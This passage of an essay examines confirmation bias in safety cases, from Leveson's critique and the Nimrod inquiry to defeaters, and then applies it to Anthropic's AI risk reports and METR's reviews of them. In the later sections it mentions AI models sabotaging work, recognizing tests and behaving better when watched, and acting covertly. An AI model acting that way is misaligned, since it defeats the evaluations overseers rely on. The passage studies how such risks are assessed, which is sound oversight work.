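Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice and collect evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this *confirmation bias* first among Leveson's criticisms. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) compares safety cases with other ways of certifying dangerous systems. Leveson thinks analysts should instead look for ways the system could cause an accident.

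When honest analysts find no flaw in a system, the strength of that evidence depends on what they were looking for. Suppose an aircraft has a 20% chance of having a fatal flaw. If it has one, analysts hunting for flaws would find it 80% of the time, while analysts collecting support for a safety case would find it 20% of the time. The chance of a flaw falls to about 5% if the first team finds nothing, but only to about 17% if the second team does. Both teams could report that they know of no fatal flaw, and an overseer who doesn't know how they looked can't tell how strongly either report supports the claim that the aircraft is safe.

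According to Andrew Rae, Leveson also suggests that a safety case draws the regulator into the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator ought to be their adversary. Peter Ladkin quotes Rae's summary in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so, and gives the Nimrod as an example.

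Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint in his list of a dozen common faults in military safety cases. He said they are written to argue that an aircraft is safe rather than to find out how a hazard might make it unsafe, which makes them "self-fulfilling prophesies". Other faults on his list were excessive length, heavy use of outside consultants, and oversized diagrams.

But the Nimrod safety case is weak evidence that the form of the argument was to blame. BAE Systems rushed the safety case, the ministry's team gave it to someone fairly junior, and the independent adviser didn't read it. People this careless would probably also do a bad job of looking for hazards. Investigators also study safety cases mostly after accidents, so we rarely see the ones that led someone to fix a hazard. Haddon-Cave thought safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and recommended that the ministry keep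 them.

Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. American aircraft makers have to show that their designs meet specific requirements, and the regulator lets some engineers, often the makers' own employees, approve parts of a design on its behalf. These engineers have every reason to want the design to pass, yet airliners are very safe. This is a fair challenge to the idea that wanting a favourable answer ruins an assessment, but less of a challenge to Leveson. The engineers mostly check an aircraft against detailed rules that other people wrote after earlier accidents, so they have less freedom to choose what to look at than someone writing a safety case.

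In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), one contributor accepted that regulators might approve unsafe systems more often when they rely on safety cases than when they check for specific precautions, but objected to calling the cause confirmation bias. Another message in the thread comes closer to evidence. In it, a contributor who knew of companies that had submitted the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases reported seeing no sign of systematic bias among the assessors. That is one person's impression, and this kind of bias is hard to see from a single case, as with Wells's choice of studies.

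The same author did think regulations could bias people in other ways. An international standard lets developers reuse old software for a new purpose on the grounds that it is "proven in use", and the author thought the requirements for this were weak. The same reasoning led people to think the Nimrod was safe anyway.

### Guarding against a one-sided case

Some defenders of safety cases take Leveson's point seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety engineering, reject some common criticisms, such as the claim that companies write safety cases only after development is over, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. The question then is whether a company can control that bias while still using safety cases.

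One remedy is an independent assessor. Tim Kelly, a specialist at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave recommends, thinks a good safety case needs both someone skilled at writing it and someone skilled at challenging its assumptions, and that the second skill is too often missing. The Nimrod nominally had an independent assessor, but unlike the opposing lawyers who questioned Wells, that assessor had no reason to find problems.

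Audits can also overlook flaws in a safety case. Haddon-Cave cites a railway inspector's evidence to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. They asked only whether the company was following the document it had written. Judge Rosenstengel didn't judge Wells's conclusion either, but she did ask whether each step of his method was a sound way to reach an answer.

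Another answer is to require counter-arguments. Engineers can attach to each claim a *defeater*, a condition that would make the claim false or leave it without support, and then show why the condition doesn't hold. Suppose a safety case claims that fuel can't reach the hot duct because the seals on the fuel pipes are sound. A defeater would be that fuel can get there without passing through a seal, for example by overflowing when the aircraft refuels in mid-air. To answer it, the engineers would have to find out where the overflow goes. Haddon-Cave concluded that such an overflow was the most likely cause of the fire.

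By listing defeaters, the company also tells an overseer in advance what would change its mind, whereas nothing would change the mind of Haack's sham reasoner. But an author who believes the system is safe may list only the defeaters that are easy to answer. Defeaters are more useful if someone else supplies them, particularly someone who uses the system. No operators at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

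Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. He also proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" and redefining them as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The proposal agrees with advice from Kelly and his colleague John McDermid, who thought a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. They also warned against trying to "reverse engineer" the safety case that an old aircraft's designers should have written.

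The new name may improve people's mindset, but the author is still trying to confirm a conclusion. It seems more important that the document has a place for unfinished work. An author can then leave a hazard open without undermining the argument, and readers will expect some hazards to be open.

Many industries rely on these safeguards, but evidence on how well they work is limited. Habli and colleagues ask whether safety cases are effective and worth their cost, and observe that the same question remains unanswered for most safety activities. Hobbs writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

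*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that calculating how confident a safety case should make us would give trustworthy results in practice, so such calculations may not solve the problem. The people who propose them don't usually run a controlled experiment or compare the results with historical cases. They present an example in which the answer looks plausible, which is a rather one-sided test.

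### A survey of 16 employees

AI companies have started to write similar documents. In a pilot report from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of its models sabotaging people's work in ways that lead to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic has since published longer risk reports, and METR has reviewed parts of those too.

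One part of the February 2026 report concerned AI models that could do research and development without people. If a model could automate AI research, for instance, AI might improve much faster than anyone could handle. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. The argument went roughly like this:

1. Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and isn't close to being able to.
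2. So it can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so the model can't fully automate those either.
4. The risk is therefore low for now.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of working independently that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey was weak support.

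The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", even though 40% is not a very low chance.

Staff could also tell from the survey which answer was expected. Its introduction described it as a main input to the decision on whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy requires stricter precautions. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor, along with the small number of people surveyed.

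Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they had meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Those explanations may well be true, but some of the other 11 could also have misunderstood the question, and nobody seems to have asked them. Following up only the unwelcome answers can change a "yes" to a "no" but never the reverse, much as Wells's standards for participation rates could exclude van der Mark's study but not Liou's. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

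Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and dropped the objection from an updated version. The mistake was small, but METR could find it only because Anthropic had shared details that weren't in the public report, whereas QinetiQ could have found much larger mistakes by opening the reports it was supposed to check.

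METR rated Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 isn't close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
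| This would also hold if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR doubted the claim in the second row because a model could make AI research far faster without fully automating it. For example, a model might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people only chose what to study. That would fall short of full automation but could still cause the dangers Anthropic was worried about. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields was, such as biology or cybersecurity.

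METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, based on evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months with no credible reports that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence.

This was a sensible way to treat a weak argument, but part of METR's other evidence came from months of public use. That evidence wasn't available before Anthropic released the model, and it wouldn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally. An overseer who has to decide before release depends much more on the quality of the company's own argument.

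### What the reviewers could see

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the tree structure of a traditional safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of the models themselves.

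The combined strength of four such claims depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the chance of this kind of misalignment starts at 20%, and each claim halves the odds. If the claims are independent, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If they all rest on one assumption, they provide little more evidence than a single claim, and the chance falls only to about 11%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, both the assessment and the experience with earlier models are less reassuring.

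Anthropic lists three other limitations in this section, including that models might be better at acting covertly than the company thinks. These are broad defeaters aimed at important parts of the argument. The section also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent assessor of whether Claude models are safe.

METR's outside review of this section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove anything it liked, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion. That is somewhat reassuring, but the right of veto is still a problem because readers would see only the reviews that Anthropic allowed and might never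 hear about one it had blocked.

METR had much better access when it looked at AI research again that autumn. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and a lot of other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

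The disagreement seems to have been largely about how close Anthropic's research speed-up from AI was to twofold. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

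Both "less than two" and "roughly two" accurately describe 1.97. If the threshold is 2, however, "less than two" sounds like a pass, while "roughly two" sounds like a reason to look more closely. An author who wants to show that risk is low will naturally choose "less than two", perhaps without noticing the choice.

The public can't settle the matter from the data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

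Publishing the missing evidence would have a real downside, so readers shouldn't assume the worst because it was withheld. METR had seen the evidence and could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, which gives readers much more to go on than Anthropic's word. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and people at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have interpreted the same data differently.

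The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also ask for an outside review of the risk report, and the company's management doesn't choose that review. The Trust hadn't asked for one of the August report when Zvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and Zvi thought it should at least do so next time.
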